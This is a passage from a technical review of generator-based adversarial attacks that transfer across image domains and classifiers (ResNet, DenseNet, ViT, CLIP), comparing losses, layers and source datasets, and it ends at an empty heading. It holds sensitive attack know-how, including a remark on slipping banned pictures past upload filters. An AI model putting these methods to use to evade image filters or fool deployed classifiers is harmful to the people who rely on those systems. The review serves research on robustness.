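On ResNet-50, the X-ray generator beat random noise by 4 points, and the comics generator beat it by nearly 16. The margin over noise was wider on VGG-19, which was the easiest of the three models to fool with any perturbation. DenseNet-121 was the hardest to fool, even though it has the same architecture as the surrogate.

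These figures also show how much the earlier success depended on the ImageNet surrogate. The paintings generator trained against ResNet-152 fooled VGG-19 on 85.88% of photographs and DenseNet-121 on 75.21%. With the X-ray surrogate and the same source images, loss and budget, the rates were 47.12% and 29.00%. These drops of 39 and 46 points are each more than five times the gain from changing the loss. The surrogate's architecture changed along with its training data, but against DenseNet-121 the change in architecture should have helped, if anything.

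Naseer and colleagues' conclusion gives much higher figures, about 88% and 72%. These figures match the results at a budget of 32, where Gaussian noise alone fools VGG-19 on 61.07% of photographs and ResNet-50 on 47.21%.

Every generator in this experiment used the relativistic loss, so without a cross-entropy control the results cannot show whether that loss helped. It would be risky to assume that the gain of 7 to 9 points with the ImageNet surrogate applies here, because the advantage in gradient size depends on how confident the surrogate is. The pneumonia version of CheXNet has a single output, for which softmax always gives 1 and both losses stay at zero, so Naseer and colleagues presumably used something like Rajpurkar and colleagues' other version, which has 14 outputs, one per disease. Suppose it gives one disease a probability of 30% and the other 13 a probability of 5% each. Softmax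 over the 14 logits gives the leading disease only 0.385, so the gradient for its logit has size 0.615 under plain cross-entropy and 0.929 under the relativistic loss. The ratio is 1.5, compared with nearly 240 in the earlier example with logits 8, 2 and 0.

The relativistic attack was slightly weaker than GAP in a later full-domain-shift test. Nakka and Alahi measured the average accuracy of classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft at 70.7% after the relativistic attack and 69.8% after GAP, although the two methods differ in more than their loss.

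#### Traces of ImageNet in the surrogate

Rajpurkar and colleagues started CheXNet's training from weights pretrained on ImageNet and normalized its inputs by the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet's images. If Naseer and colleagues' copy was trained the same way, the surrogate and target had something in common before the attack began.

Pretraining both networks on ImageNet can make attacks transfer much better between them. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of chest X-ray classifiers with different architectures and used one to attack the other. When both classifiers started from ImageNet weights, the attack cut the target's AUC from 0.78 to 0.50, which is equivalent to guessing. When both started from random weights, it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. On slides of lymph-node tissue, however,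 attacks transferred slightly less between the pretrained networks. The surrogates and targets also trained on the same medical images, so these results are only indirect evidence about an attack from X-rays to photographs. Naseer and colleagues did not include a surrogate trained on X-rays from random weights, which would settle the question.

#### A stronger kind of noise

Gaussian noise is also a weak baseline. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and colleagues, 2018) tested patterns from computer graphics that need no training and no surrogate. One of these, Perlin noise, has winding bands like those in marble or wood. At a budget of 16, a single Perlin pattern reduced accuracy to 13.3% on VGG-19 and 22.6% on ResNet-50. At the same budget, the best generator that Naseer and colleagues trained with the X-ray surrogate,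 using comics as training images, reduced accuracy to 29.25% and 43.91%.

The comparison somewhat favors Perlin noise because that pattern was the most effective of 1,000 on Inception-v3, and picking it required access to an ImageNet classifier. But even the median Perlin pattern caused errors on 57.7% of photographs with Inception-v3, compared with 27.0% for random pixel noise. Naseer and colleagues' test therefore shows that their generators learned something more harmful than unstructured noise, but not that they learned more than a generic texture.

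### Which source images work best

The ranking of the source sets changes with the target. Comics did best when the attack transferred from the X-ray surrogate to its ImageNet targets, and ImageNet photographs did best when it transferred from ResNet-152 to the VGG networks. Paintings did best against adversarially trained classifiers, which learn from adversarial examples as well as clean images.

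Those targets were Inception networks hardened with the method in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which takes its adversarial examples from other, fixed classifiers. The method protects mainly against transferred attacks, and the networks remain much weaker against an attacker who can compute their gradients. Naseer and colleagues trained their generators against an ordinary Inception-v3 and reported these success rates on 1,000 photographs at a budget of 16:

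| Source images | Output smoothed | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Hardened Inception-v3 | Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | No | 99.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 |
| Paintings | Yes | 97.6 | 85.2 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet | No | 97.5 | 55.4 | 36.4 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 90.5 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| Comics | No | 99.8 | 39.3 | 23.3 |

The three generators are nearly indistinguishable on the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2. On its hardened version, paintings beat ImageNet photographs by 28 points and comics by more than 41. The same order held on 5,000 other photographs, where the unsmoothed attacks raised the hardened network's error rate by 33.24, 19.84 and 12.82 points. GAP, also trained against Inception-v3, raised it by only 3.76 points, but it differs from these generators in more than its loss. (The table omits smoothed comics because its three printed results for hardened networks, 60.3,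 58.8 and 42.8, are identical to those of a different attack elsewhere in the same comparison. One of the two rows is almost certainly a copying error.)

So source images that resemble the target's are not always better, even with the same loss and surrogate. The first NeurIPS reviewer wondered whether the attack was related to style transfer, since the perturbed photographs had a painterly texture. Naseer and colleagues replied with a plot of VGG-16's internal features for 100 photographs, their perturbed versions, and versions restyled as paintings or comics. The perturbed images were separate from both other groups, which suggests that the generator does more than change a photograph's style, though a two-dimensional plot of 100 images is weak evidence.

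### Training length and smoothing

More passes through the paintings raised the generator's success against the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 but lowered it against the hardened version. Naseer and colleagues therefore trained for ten passes on paintings, comics or X-rays when attacking ordinary networks, and stopped early when attacking hardened ones. They don't explain how they chose the stopping point. If they used results on the hardened targets to choose it, an attacker without access to those targets could not do the same.

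They attribute this to ordinary and hardened networks relying on different features. As the generator trains against an ordinary classifier, it gradually comes to produce the kind of perturbation that hardened networks have learned to resist. The images are consistent with this explanation, since early perturbations are smooth and later ones contain what they call "locally strong patterns".

Smoothing removes such fine detail directly. Naseer and colleagues blurred the generator's raw output before clipping it to the budget, replacing each pixel with a Gaussian-weighted average of the 3×3 block around it, with a standard deviation of one pixel. Stripes one pixel wide keep about a tenth of their contrast under this blur, while stripes that repeat every eight pixels keep 84%. On the hardened Inception-ResNet-v2, blurring raised the paintings generator's success rate from 64.8% to 75.9% and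 the ImageNet generator's from 36.4% to 68.9%. On the ordinary version, it lowered their success rates by 2 and 7 points, respectively. Larger blocks weakened the attack on both versions because heavy blurring removes most of the pattern.

Naseer and colleagues took the idea of smoothing from Dong and colleagues, who blurred the gradient in a per-image attack. Dong and colleagues wanted a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels, so that it depends less on the exact regions the surrogate relies on. Averaging the gradient over all those shifts is approximately the same as blurring it once. This derivation does not cover blurring a generator's output, so the case for smoothing in generators is empirical.

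Independent evidence also suggests that hardened networks are especially vulnerable to coarse patterns. Co and colleagues tested another untrained pattern, the repeating bands of Gabor noise, on the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2. The error rate rose with the spacing of the bands, with a correlation of 0.90. Co and colleagues suggest that the adversarial examples used to harden the network contained mostly fine detail.

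Coarseness may also account for much of the advantage of paintings. Blurring cut the paintings generator's lead over the ImageNet generator on the hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 from 28.4 points to 7.0. Training length could contribute to the remaining difference, since one pass through ImageNet uses about as many images as 15 passes through the paintings, and longer training hurts on these targets. But training length can't explain the whole ranking, because comics were the smallest of the three sets and did worst.

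With both adjustments, the paintings generator overtook the best per-image attack in the comparison, which combines Dong and colleagues' method with DIM. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, that attack averaged 43.8% on the three hardened networks, while the smoothed paintings generator averaged 81.7%. On three ordinary networks, the attack averaged 67.9% and the generator averaged 99.5% without smoothing. Naseer and colleagues call these "absolute" gains of 86.5% and 46.6%, but those figures are relative increases, and the absolute gains are 37.9 and 31.6 percentage points. None of the comparisons on hardened networks varies only the loss.

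## Which features to disrupt: layers, single neurons and self-supervised encoders

*Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) trains a generator to maximize the distance between a surrogate's clean and perturbed intermediate activations. The loss needs no labels or class scores. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* also targets one intermediate layer, but lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed activations instead. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths.

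### Distance and cosine similarity

The activations at layer l form a feature map, f(x), a grid of positions with one value per channel at each position. The generator maximises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences over all positions and channels. Suppose a feature map has only two values, and a clean image gives (3, 4).

| Perturbed features | Cosine similarity to (3, 4) | Distance from (3, 4) |
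|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 1 | 5 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 4.47 |

Under the distance loss, (6, 8) scores better than (5, 0). Under the cosine loss, (5, 0) scores better, and (6, 8) counts as no change because both values have doubled. Activations that have passed through a ReLU can't be negative, so their cosine similarity to (3, 4) can't fall below its value at (5, 0), whereas the distance could grow indefinitely if the pixel budget allowed it.

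The layers above determine which change does more damage. In a network of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling with no bias terms, doubling every activation would double every logit and leave the prediction unchanged. Real networks have biases, so doubling can matter, but an attack trained with the distance loss probably uses some of its perturbation budget on changes that do little. The effect seems small in practice. When Nakka and Alahi later tested both attacks on classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, average accuracy was 50.1% after the distance attack and 50.9% after the cosine attack.

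### Which layer to attack

Nakka and Salzmann trained generators to disrupt features from successive blocks of five surrogate ImageNet classifiers, each time using 10,000 images from ImageNet, comics or paintings. For each surrogate, the same middle layer nearly always gave the best transfer, whatever the training images or target. Early and late layers did worse. The best layer was the first convolution of the fourth block for VGG-16 and the eighth dense block they tested for DenseNet-121.

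They explain this with pictures of what the filters respond to. Early filters respond to colours and edges, late filters to whole objects, and middle filters to textures that look alike across networks. They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers represent the same images, with a maximum of 1. The VGG-16 layer they attack scores 0.75 against DenseNet-121's eighth block, while the last layers they compared score 0.45.

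Similarity between networks can't fully explain why some layers transfer better than others, though. An early layer of ResNet-152 has a similarity of 0.83 to an early block of DenseNet-121, higher than the 0.76 for the middle layers that transfer best. Nakka and Salzmann also observed that attacks on early layers needed a larger perturbation budget. A good layer to attack must therefore have features that are similar across networks and easy to disrupt with small pixel changes.

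*Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) relied on similarity alone and chose different layers. It used an image-similarity score to compare the average feature maps of several ImageNet classifiers, found that the first layers were most alike, and applied its generator loss there. Its results don't directly contradict the later ablation because its method produces one fixed pattern for all images, but the two papers show how much the choice of layer depends on the similarity measure.

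The ablation used ImageNet classifiers and object detectors as targets, and picking the layer required looking at transfer results. The choice may not carry over to other training data. Nakka and Salzmann attacked block 12 instead of block 8 when their surrogate was CheXNet, a chest X-ray classifier with DenseNet-121's architecture.

### Results across image domains

Nakka and Salzmann compared their loss with GAP and with relativistic cross-entropy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 10. The table gives average fooling rates in percent.

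| Surrogate trained on | Source images | GAP | Relativistic | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 73.5 | 76.5 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet | Comics | 71.3 | 75.8 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet | Paintings | 66.5 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet | Chest X-rays | 37.8 | 37.2 | 56.7 |
| Chest X-rays | Comics | 60.9 | 51.9 | 70.3 |
| Chest X-rays | Paintings | 68.0 | 57.5 | 70.7 |
| Chest X-rays | Chest X-rays | 37.1 | 34.5 | 60.4 |

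(With ImageNet surrogates, each figure averages 20 pairs of different networks. The paper's own averages for comics, paintings and X-rays are higher because they include attacks on the surrogate itself, so the figures here are recalculated.)

With ImageNet surrogates, the feature loss's advantage over relativistic cross-entropy grows as the source images become less like photographs, from 10 points with ImageNet to nearly 20 with X-rays. However, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and comics or paintings as source images, both older attacks fooled ResNet-152 more often than the feature loss did.

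The last three rows compare the losses with an X-ray surrogate, which the 2019 experiments never did. GAP beat relativistic cross-entropy with all three sources, by about 7 points on average, so the relativistic loss's gain with an ImageNet surrogate did not carry over to the X-ray surrogate. The feature loss still beat both, though with paintings it led GAP by less than 3 points.

But differences between implementations can be larger than differences between losses. Naseer and colleagues reported a fooling rate of 29.0% on DenseNet-121 for a generator trained on paintings with the relativistic loss, an X-ray surrogate and a budget of 10. Nakka and Salzmann reported 55.3% for what should be the same attack. The two groups may have used different copies of the surrogate, but a 26-point gap between nominally identical attacks makes a 3-point lead hard to interpret.

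The effect of the surrogate's training data also depends on the source images. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and paintings as source images, the feature loss fools the other four networks 88.7% of the time when the surrogate was trained on ImageNet and 68.9% when it was trained on X-rays. With X-rays as source images, the rates are 50.6% for the ImageNet surrogate and 59.2% for the X-ray surrogate. A surrogate that has learned to distinguish features in the source images may give the generator a better signal, even when the targets classify something else. The different layers also complicate this comparison.

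Nakka and Salzmann also attacked four object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. The detectors were trained on a separate dataset, PASCAL VOC, and their mean average precision on clean images averaged 62.7 out of 100. At a budget of 16, generators trained on comics with the relativistic loss cut this to 21.1, and those trained with the feature loss cut it to 10.0. With ImageNet as the source, the gap was smaller, at 14.4 for the relativistic loss and 9.3 for the feature loss.

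Nakka and Salzmann also used the same feature loss in an ordinary ten-step attack on each image separately. This attack and the generator both nearly always fooled the surrogate, but the per-image attack fooled other networks 41.8% of the time and the generator 86.8%. That 45-point difference is much larger than the 10 points separating the feature loss from relativistic cross-entropy in the same setting. A stronger per-image attack, with momentum or random resizing, would have narrowed the gap. Even so, much of the transfer seems to come from training one network to find a perturbation that works on many images. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the feature-distance and relativistic generators performed best on standard convolutional networks.

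### Attacking one channel at a time

Nakka and Alahi examined how the distance loss changes the 512 channels of the VGG-16 layer it attacks. One channel changed far more than any other, a handful changed moderately, and about 424 barely changed. The eight most affected channels all respond to similar circular textures, and the generator put much the same circular pattern on every image. They found the same repetition in perturbations from *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, and argue that such attacks are limited by how well that one texture works on the target.

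The formulas may explain why both losses do this. Suppose four channels each have a clean value of 1, and the perturbation can add 9 in total.

| How the increase is spread | Perturbed values | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one channel | (10, 1, 1, 1) | 9 | 0.64 |
| Evenly on two | (5.5, 5.5, 1, 1) | 6.36 | 0.82 |
| Evenly on four | (3.25, 3.25, 3.25, 3.25) | 4.5 | 1 |

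The concentrated change scores best under both losses. In a real network, an attacker can't exchange movement in one channel for movement in another at a fixed rate, so this is only a tendency, but it matches what Nakka and Alahi saw.

Their method, Neuron Attack for Transferability (NAT), trains a separate generator for each channel, which they call a neuron. The generator for channel j maximises

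‖fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′)‖²

where fⱼ is that channel's part of the feature map. Training 512 generators on all of ImageNet would have cost too much, so they first trained each on about 3% of it, for around 15 minutes. They ranked the results by how well they fooled a held-out DenseNet-121 and trained the best 40 on the full training set.

NAT's top-ranked generator, which attacks channel 250, fooled 16 convolutional ImageNet networks 84.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for the whole-layer distance loss. Under full domain shift, on the nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, it reduced average accuracy from 90.81% to 40.94%, while the whole-layer loss reduced it to 50.06%. NAT did better on all six targets with squeeze-and-excitation layers, which reweight channels, but worse on two of the three plain ResNet-50 models. On the bird ResNet-50, for example, accuracy fell to 36.52%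 under NAT and to 23.56% under the whole-layer loss.

NAT's advantage probably comes from testing 512 channels and keeping those whose disruption transfers, rather than from attacking a single channel. In Nakka and Alahi's results, the generator for channel 241 produces the same circular pattern as the whole-layer attack. It fooled DenseNet-121 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the whole-layer generator, and ResNet-152 66.7% of the time, compared with 68.5%. (On RegNet, another convolutional network, it was about nine points weaker.) So the whole-layer loss already behaves much like a single-channel attack, but on a channel that happens to be easy to move. The generator for channel 250 did better, reaching 91.0% on DenseNet-121 and 89.1% on ResNet-152.

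The older losses did not benefit from that search. A fairer test would train many whole-layer generators, with different layers or random starting weights, and use the same held-out network to pick the best. NAT's ranking was also imperfect. The generator for channel 391 ranked sixth but was more than four points better on ImageNet targets than the one ranked first.

### What several queries change

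Each of the 40 generators produces a different pattern, so an attacker can try several on the same image. Nakka and Alahi count the attack as successful if any one of them works.

| Queries per image | Average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 90.81% |
| 1 | 40.94% |
| 10 | 17.97% |
| 40 | 12.38% |

Allowing ten attempts changes the threat model. In the strict version of full domain shift, the attacker can't query the target. A generator that gets one attempt meets that condition, because the attacker sends one image and needs nothing back. With ten attempts, the attacker must either see the target's outputs to learn which version worked or have a goal for which one success in ten is enough, such as getting a banned picture past an upload filter. The defender can also respond to repeated attempts by limiting submissions or looking for near-copies of the same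 picture.

An attacker who can see the labels returned by the target can also use other attacks. Wang and colleagues class attacks that use these labels as decision-based, separate from transfer attacks. Decision-based attacks would be a natural comparison for NAT at ten or forty queries. Nakka and Alahi compare NAT only with older generators that get one attempt each, so part of the drop from 50.06% to 12.38% comes from NAT's 39 extra attempts.

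Although the patterns look diverse, they tend to fail on the same images. Ten attempts leave 17.97% of images correctly classified, roughly what two independent attempts would achieve. If each attempt left 40.94% independently of the others, two would leave 16.8% and ten would leave about 0.01%.

The choice of held-out network had a modest effect. In a separate comparison at forty queries, average accuracy was 13.6% when DenseNet-121 ranked the channels, 9.5% when ResNet-152 did, and 14.6% when the ranking used only VGG-16, the surrogate itself. An attacker therefore doesn't need a second network. Nakka and Alahi caution that all nine targets are built on ResNet designs, which may favour ResNet-152 for ranking the channels.

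### Surrogates trained without labels

NAT's top generator fooled seven vision transformers only 25.0% of the time on average. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) address this weakness by using transformers trained without class labels as surrogates. They argue that labels reduce an image to a single category, and that a network trained without them keeps more information that other networks also use.

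Wu and colleagues' Dual Self-supervised ViT Features Attack (dSVA) uses two self-supervised encoders, DINO and MAE. DINO learns by matching its outputs for different views of the same image, and MAE learns by reconstructing hidden image patches. They expect DINO's features to capture overall shape and MAE's to capture local texture.

A vision transformer divides the image into patches and represents each as a vector. In every layer, it computes a query, a key and a value from each vector, and compares queries with keys to set how much each patch draws on the others. Wu and colleagues got better transfer by attacking DINO's keys and MAE's queries than by attacking the layer's final output, which most feature attacks would use. Their generator minimises the equally weighted sum of two cosine similarities, one between the DINO keys of the clean and perturbed images and one between their MAE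 queries. An optional step gives more weight to patches that receive more attention. The best layer to attack was the second-to-last, deeper than the middle layers that work best in convolutional networks. Perhaps later layers specialise less when an encoder isn't trained to separate classes, although transfer still fell at the last layer.

Wu and colleagues tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 10, and on the same three fine-grained datasets as NAT. The rates below are percentages, averaged over groups of targets.

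| Surrogate and loss | 6 convolutional ImageNet networks | 6 other ImageNet networks | 9 bird, car and aircraft networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 with labels, cosine feature loss | 83.9 | 25.6 | 68.0 |
| Vision transformer with labels, cosine feature loss | 34.5 | 17.8 | not reported |
| Vision transformer with labels, relativistic loss | 84.7 | 66.5 | not reported |
| DINO | 78.8 | 51.4 | 51.8 |
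| MAE | 83.4 | 49.5 | 51.8 |
| DINO and MAE together | 91.7 | 67.3 | 69.8 |

(The cosine feature loss is that of *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. The first two columns are fooling rates. Wu and colleagues call the measure in the last column "transferability", and the dSVA figures there are for the version with attention weighting and the standard patch spacing.)

For new architectures, training the surrogate without labels seems to help a feature loss. When Wu and colleagues applied their loss to DINO, MAE and a supervised vision transformer, both self-supervised encoders beat the supervised one on every ImageNet target. But the relativistic loss, with a supervised transformer as its only surrogate, beat either encoder alone and came within a point of dSVA, which used both, on the non-convolutional targets. Feature losses are therefore not always better than class-score losses. The cosine loss of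 *Beyond ImageNet Attack* did badly on the supervised transformer, while relativistic cross-entropy did well.

The evidence for new domains is much weaker. On the nine bird, car and aircraft networks, dSVA leads a supervised DenseNet-169 by only 1.8 points, compared with 7.8 on convolutional ImageNet networks. Either encoder alone does worse than DenseNet-169, and the best of the eight single-encoder versions Wu and colleagues tried reaches only 61.9%. The choice of supervised surrogate makes a larger difference. With the same cosine feature loss, VGG-19 averages 52.7% and ResNet-152 averages 51.8%, both well below DenseNet-169.

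Results are mixed on simpler datasets. The supervised VGG-19 surrogate reached 39.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 26.9% for the best dSVA version. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to the target's VGG-like architecture. The two methods' best results were almost equal on house numbers, and dSVA led by about two points on STL-10, a set of everyday objects.

None of these cross-domain tests includes a supervised vision transformer trained with the same loss, so they can't separate the effect of dropping labels from that of changing the architecture or adding a second surrogate. DINO and MAE were also trained on ImageNet's photographs, though without its labels. Wu and colleagues chose the original DINO over its successor, which was trained on far more images, to keep the comparison fair. Testing whether a surrogate needs ImageNet images at all would require an encoder trained on other images.

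## Frequency bands and image-text models as training signals

A feature loss doesn't distinguish changes in the surrogate's activations that matter only for the source images from changes that would matter for any kind of image. Two lines of work try to make this distinction using information from outside the source data. One assumes that some spatial frequencies vary more than others between kinds of image. The other uses CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images.

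### Which frequencies belong to a domain

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) expresses each colour channel of an image as a sum of cosine patterns, from a flat field to stripes that alternate at almost every pixel. A coefficient gives each pattern's strength, and the inverse transform (IDCT) turns the coefficients back into pixels. *FACL-Attack* (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024) divides the patterns into three bands, with boundaries at frequencies 7 and 112 for a 224×224 image. Along one axis, pattern f repeats every 448/f pixels, so the middle band covers patterns that repeat every 4 to 64 pixels. The low band holds broader variation, including overall brightness, and the high band holds the finest detail.

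They treat the low and high bands as domain-specific and the middle band, which they associate with object shapes, as common to all domains. This division comes from research on classifiers that generalise to new kinds of image. The frequencies that help a classifier generalise aren't necessarily the ones an attack should damage, so the evidence for using these bands in an attack has to come from the experiments.

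FACL-Attack uses the bands in two places. The first is a random alteration of the source images, which Yang and colleagues apply to half of each batch before it reaches the generator:

T(x) = IDCT( DCT(x + ξ) ⊙ M )

Here ξ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8, and ⊙ multiplies each coefficient by the matching entry of a mask M. Each entry of M is 1 in the middle band and a random number between 0.99 and 1.01 in the low and high bands.

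With these settings, the module mainly adds noise spread evenly over all three bands, and the mask contributes little. If the noise is on the usual 0–255 scale, a standard deviation of 8 per pixel becomes a standard deviation of 8 on every DCT coefficient, including those in the middle band. The mask changes a coefficient by at most 1%, so it can add as much as 8 only where the coefficient is 800 or larger. Most high-frequency coefficients in a photograph are far below that. The coefficient for overall brightness is much larger, about 28,700 for a mid-grey image, but the mask shifts the brightness by at most 1.3 grey levels.

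The second use is in the loss. Yang and colleagues keep the cosine feature loss of *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, cos(f(x), f(x′)), and add a contrastive loss, meaning one that pulls some pairs of features together and pushes others apart. They filter the clean and perturbed images to keep only the middle band and pass both through the surrogate, which gives features m and m′. Doing the same with the low and high bands gives r and r′. The added loss is

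cos(m, m′) − cos(r, r′)

and the generator minimises a weighted sum of this and the original loss. The middle-band features move apart, while the minus sign pulls the other pair together. Features that have passed through a ReLU have similarities between 0 and 1, so an unperturbed image scores 1 − 1 = 0. A perturbation that wrecks both pairs equally also scores 0. If the similarities are 0.3 in the middle band and 0.8 elsewhere, the score is −0.5, so the added term favours perturbations that do most of their damage in the middle band.

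### What the band split contributes

Yang and colleagues trained on ImageNet with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10. They tested on the nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft that Nakka and Alahi later used, and on seven ImageNet networks, including the surrogate. The table shows the average accuracy (%) after the attack, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

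| Training | Birds, cars and aircraft | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine feature loss | 49.73 ± 1.18 | 24.20 ± 0.71 |
| With randomised images | 46.24 ± 0.21 | 20.28 ± 1.25 |
| With band-split loss | 45.36 ± 0.38 | 20.70 ± 0.61 |
| With both | 44.05 ± 1.25 | 19.66 ± 0.67 |

The complete FACL-Attack method gives the lowest accuracy on six of the nine fine-grained targets. In the main comparison, accuracy is 51.07% with the cosine loss and 7.0 points lower with FACL-Attack. Against the retrained cosine loss in the table, the reduction is 5.7 points. Randomisation alone lowers accuracy by 3.5 points and the new loss alone by 4.4, so their effects overlap considerably. Adding randomisation to the new loss lowers accuracy by a further 1.3 points, about the standard deviation of the combined method.

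The band-split loss also adds a second layer, which confounds its result. The original cosine term uses VGG-16's third pooling layer, while the added term uses the first convolution of the fourth block, which Nakka and Salzmann found to transfer best. Adding an ordinary cosine loss at this second layer, without splitting the image into bands, might recover some of the 4.4 points. Yang and colleagues do not report this test.

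Yang and colleagues' comparison of randomised bands modestly supports the frequency theory. Randomising only the middle band left accuracy on the fine-grained classifiers at 48.17%, compared with 47.78% for the high band alone and 46.24% for the low and high bands together, which is the order the theory predicts. But randomising the middle band, which is supposedly universal, also appears to help slightly, and they suggest that the Gaussian noise could be the reason. Randomising all bands gave 47.24%. They compare this with 44.05% for their complete method, but if the all-band version lacked the contrastive loss, the fair comparison is with 46.24%, which reduces the gap from 3.2 points to 1.

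The supplement compares FACL-Attack with stronger versions of *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, which has two optional modules. The attention module gives more weight to positions where the surrogate's channels respond strongly on average, and random normalisation varies the mean and spread of the training images before they reach the surrogate. With either module, *Beyond ImageNet Attack* lowered accuracy on the fine-grained targets more than FACL-Attack alone did, to 40.65% with the attention module and 43.17% with random normalisation. Adding the attention module to FACL-Attack gave the best result, 38.46%, but adding random normalisation weakened FACL-Attack to 50.06%. Yang and colleagues suspect that random normalisation conflicts with a FACL-Attack module that also simulates new image distributions. The headline comparison omits these stronger versions. Wang and colleagues found this kind of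 problem more widely when they ran transfer attacks under common settings and some failed to beat established baselines.

Yang and colleagues also chose the noise level and mask width by comparing results on the test domains, which an attacker under full domain shift could not do, though they made that comparison with a different surrogate, DenseNet-169. But the gain appears with more than one surrogate. With VGG-19, average accuracy fell from 58.71% under the cosine loss to 47.86%.

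### CLIP as a source of fixed targets

CLIP's image and text encoders output vectors in a shared space. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its caption and lowered it for mismatched pairs, so a photograph of a sofa should lie closer to the words "a photo of a sofa" than to "a photo of a bicycle".

Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022), in *GAMA*, used the image-text model CLIP to attack scenes with several objects. Their source data were Pascal VOC and MS-COCO, two collections of everyday scenes with several labels per image, and their surrogates were classifiers trained on the same collections. Before training, they wrote a caption such as "a photo depicts cat and dog" for every pair of classes that appear together in at least one image. During training, they drew captions at random for each image and kept the one whose CLIP vector was least similar to the image's.

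Call that caption's vector t and CLIP's vector for the clean image c. The surrogate's features are z for the clean image and z′ for the perturbed one. With every vector scaled to length 1, the generator minimises the sum of three terms:

- surrogate: cos(z, z′)
- text: (1/K) · ( ‖z′ − t‖² + max(0, 1 − ‖z′ − z‖) )
- image: −(1/K) · ‖z′ − c‖²

Each vector has K = 512 entries. The loss moves the perturbed features towards the ill-fitting caption and away from both the surrogate's and CLIP's features for the clean image. The max term no longer pushes z′ away from z once they are at least 1 apart.

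No perturbed image passes through CLIP, so its two vectors are constants for each image and caption, like the clean logits in relativistic cross-entropy. Every gradient reaches the generator through the surrogate. The distances also compare unrelated quantities. VGG-19 and CLIP were trained separately, so the 37th entry of a VGG-19 feature vector has nothing to do with the 37th entry of a CLIP vector. Moving z′ towards the vector for "car and bicycle" therefore doesn't make the features represent a car or a bicycle. It gives them a direction to move in, and a random vector might work as well, though Aich and colleagues don't report that control.

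The printed formula also gives CLIP very little weight. A squared distance between unit vectors is at most 4 and is divided by 512. The text and image terms together can therefore change the loss by less than 0.02, while the surrogate term can change it by 1. Yet in an ablation with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, adding each CLIP term strengthened the attack on both Pascal VOC and ImageNet. The code may weight the terms differently from the paper.

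### GAMA on unseen datasets

Aich and colleagues tested their generators on six ImageNet classifiers, which average 73.83% accuracy on clean photographs. They also trained generators with the older losses on the same source data, adapting the class-score losses to images with several labels. The table shows average accuracy after attack, in percent.

| Source images | Surrogate | Relativistic | Feature distance | Cosine feature loss | GAMA |
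|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | VGG-19 | 37.68 | 37.23 | 35.75 | 19.61 |
| Pascal VOC | ResNet-152 | 42.17 | 43.58 | 36.40 | 22.44 |
| Pascal VOC | DenseNet-169 | 50.13 | 39.17 | 36.68 | 26.12 |
| MS-COCO | VGG-19 | 36.42 | 17.10 | 24.36 | 19.83 |
| MS-COCO | ResNet-152 | 49.02 | 24.45 | 24.84 | 23.19 |
| MS-COCO | DenseNet-169 | 47.33 | 29.52 | 31.97 | 12.04 |

With Pascal VOC, GAMA leads by more than 10 points for every surrogate. With MS-COCO, it leads by 17 points for DenseNet-169 and about 1 point for ResNet-152. For VGG-19, the plain feature-distance loss does better than GAMA.

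The Pascal VOC generators also attacked eleven classifiers, two for small everyday images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and the nine for birds, cars and aircraft. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, GAMA reduced their average accuracy from 89.60% to 56.56%. The best older method, relativistic cross-entropy, reduced it to 66.02%, and both feature losses reduced it less.

GAMA's advantage shrinks when the source data are ImageNet photographs. On the nine fine-grained classifiers alone, GAMA's Pascal VOC generator left 60.4% accuracy under attack and the cosine feature loss left 72.4%, a gap of 12 points. When Yang, Jeong and Yoon later trained generators with both methods on ImageNet against VGG-16, the gap was 2.5 points. CLIP may be making up for what a narrower source dataset lacks. The choice of layer may also explain the difference, because GAMA uses whichever surrogate layer matches CLIP's 512 dimensions,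 while the older feature losses used layers chosen on ImageNet. Aich and colleagues attribute the older methods' poor results to layers that don't suit the new data.

A comparison of CLIP versions raises further doubt about where the gain comes from. Aich and colleagues trained GAMA on Pascal VOC with five versions of CLIP and concluded that transformer image encoders work best. Their ImageNet results average 19.6% accuracy with ViT-B/16, the version they adopted, but 34.2% with ViT-B/32, a transformer that cuts the image into larger patches, and about 33% with the two convolutional encoders. Three of the five versions therefore barely improve on the cosine feature loss, which left accuracy at 35.75% with VGG-19 and 36.40% with ResNet-152. The comparison may also mix surrogates. Aich and colleagues say that they used ResNet-152 throughout, but the ViT-B/16 figures match their VGG-19 results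 almost exactly.

### Sending the perturbed image through CLIP

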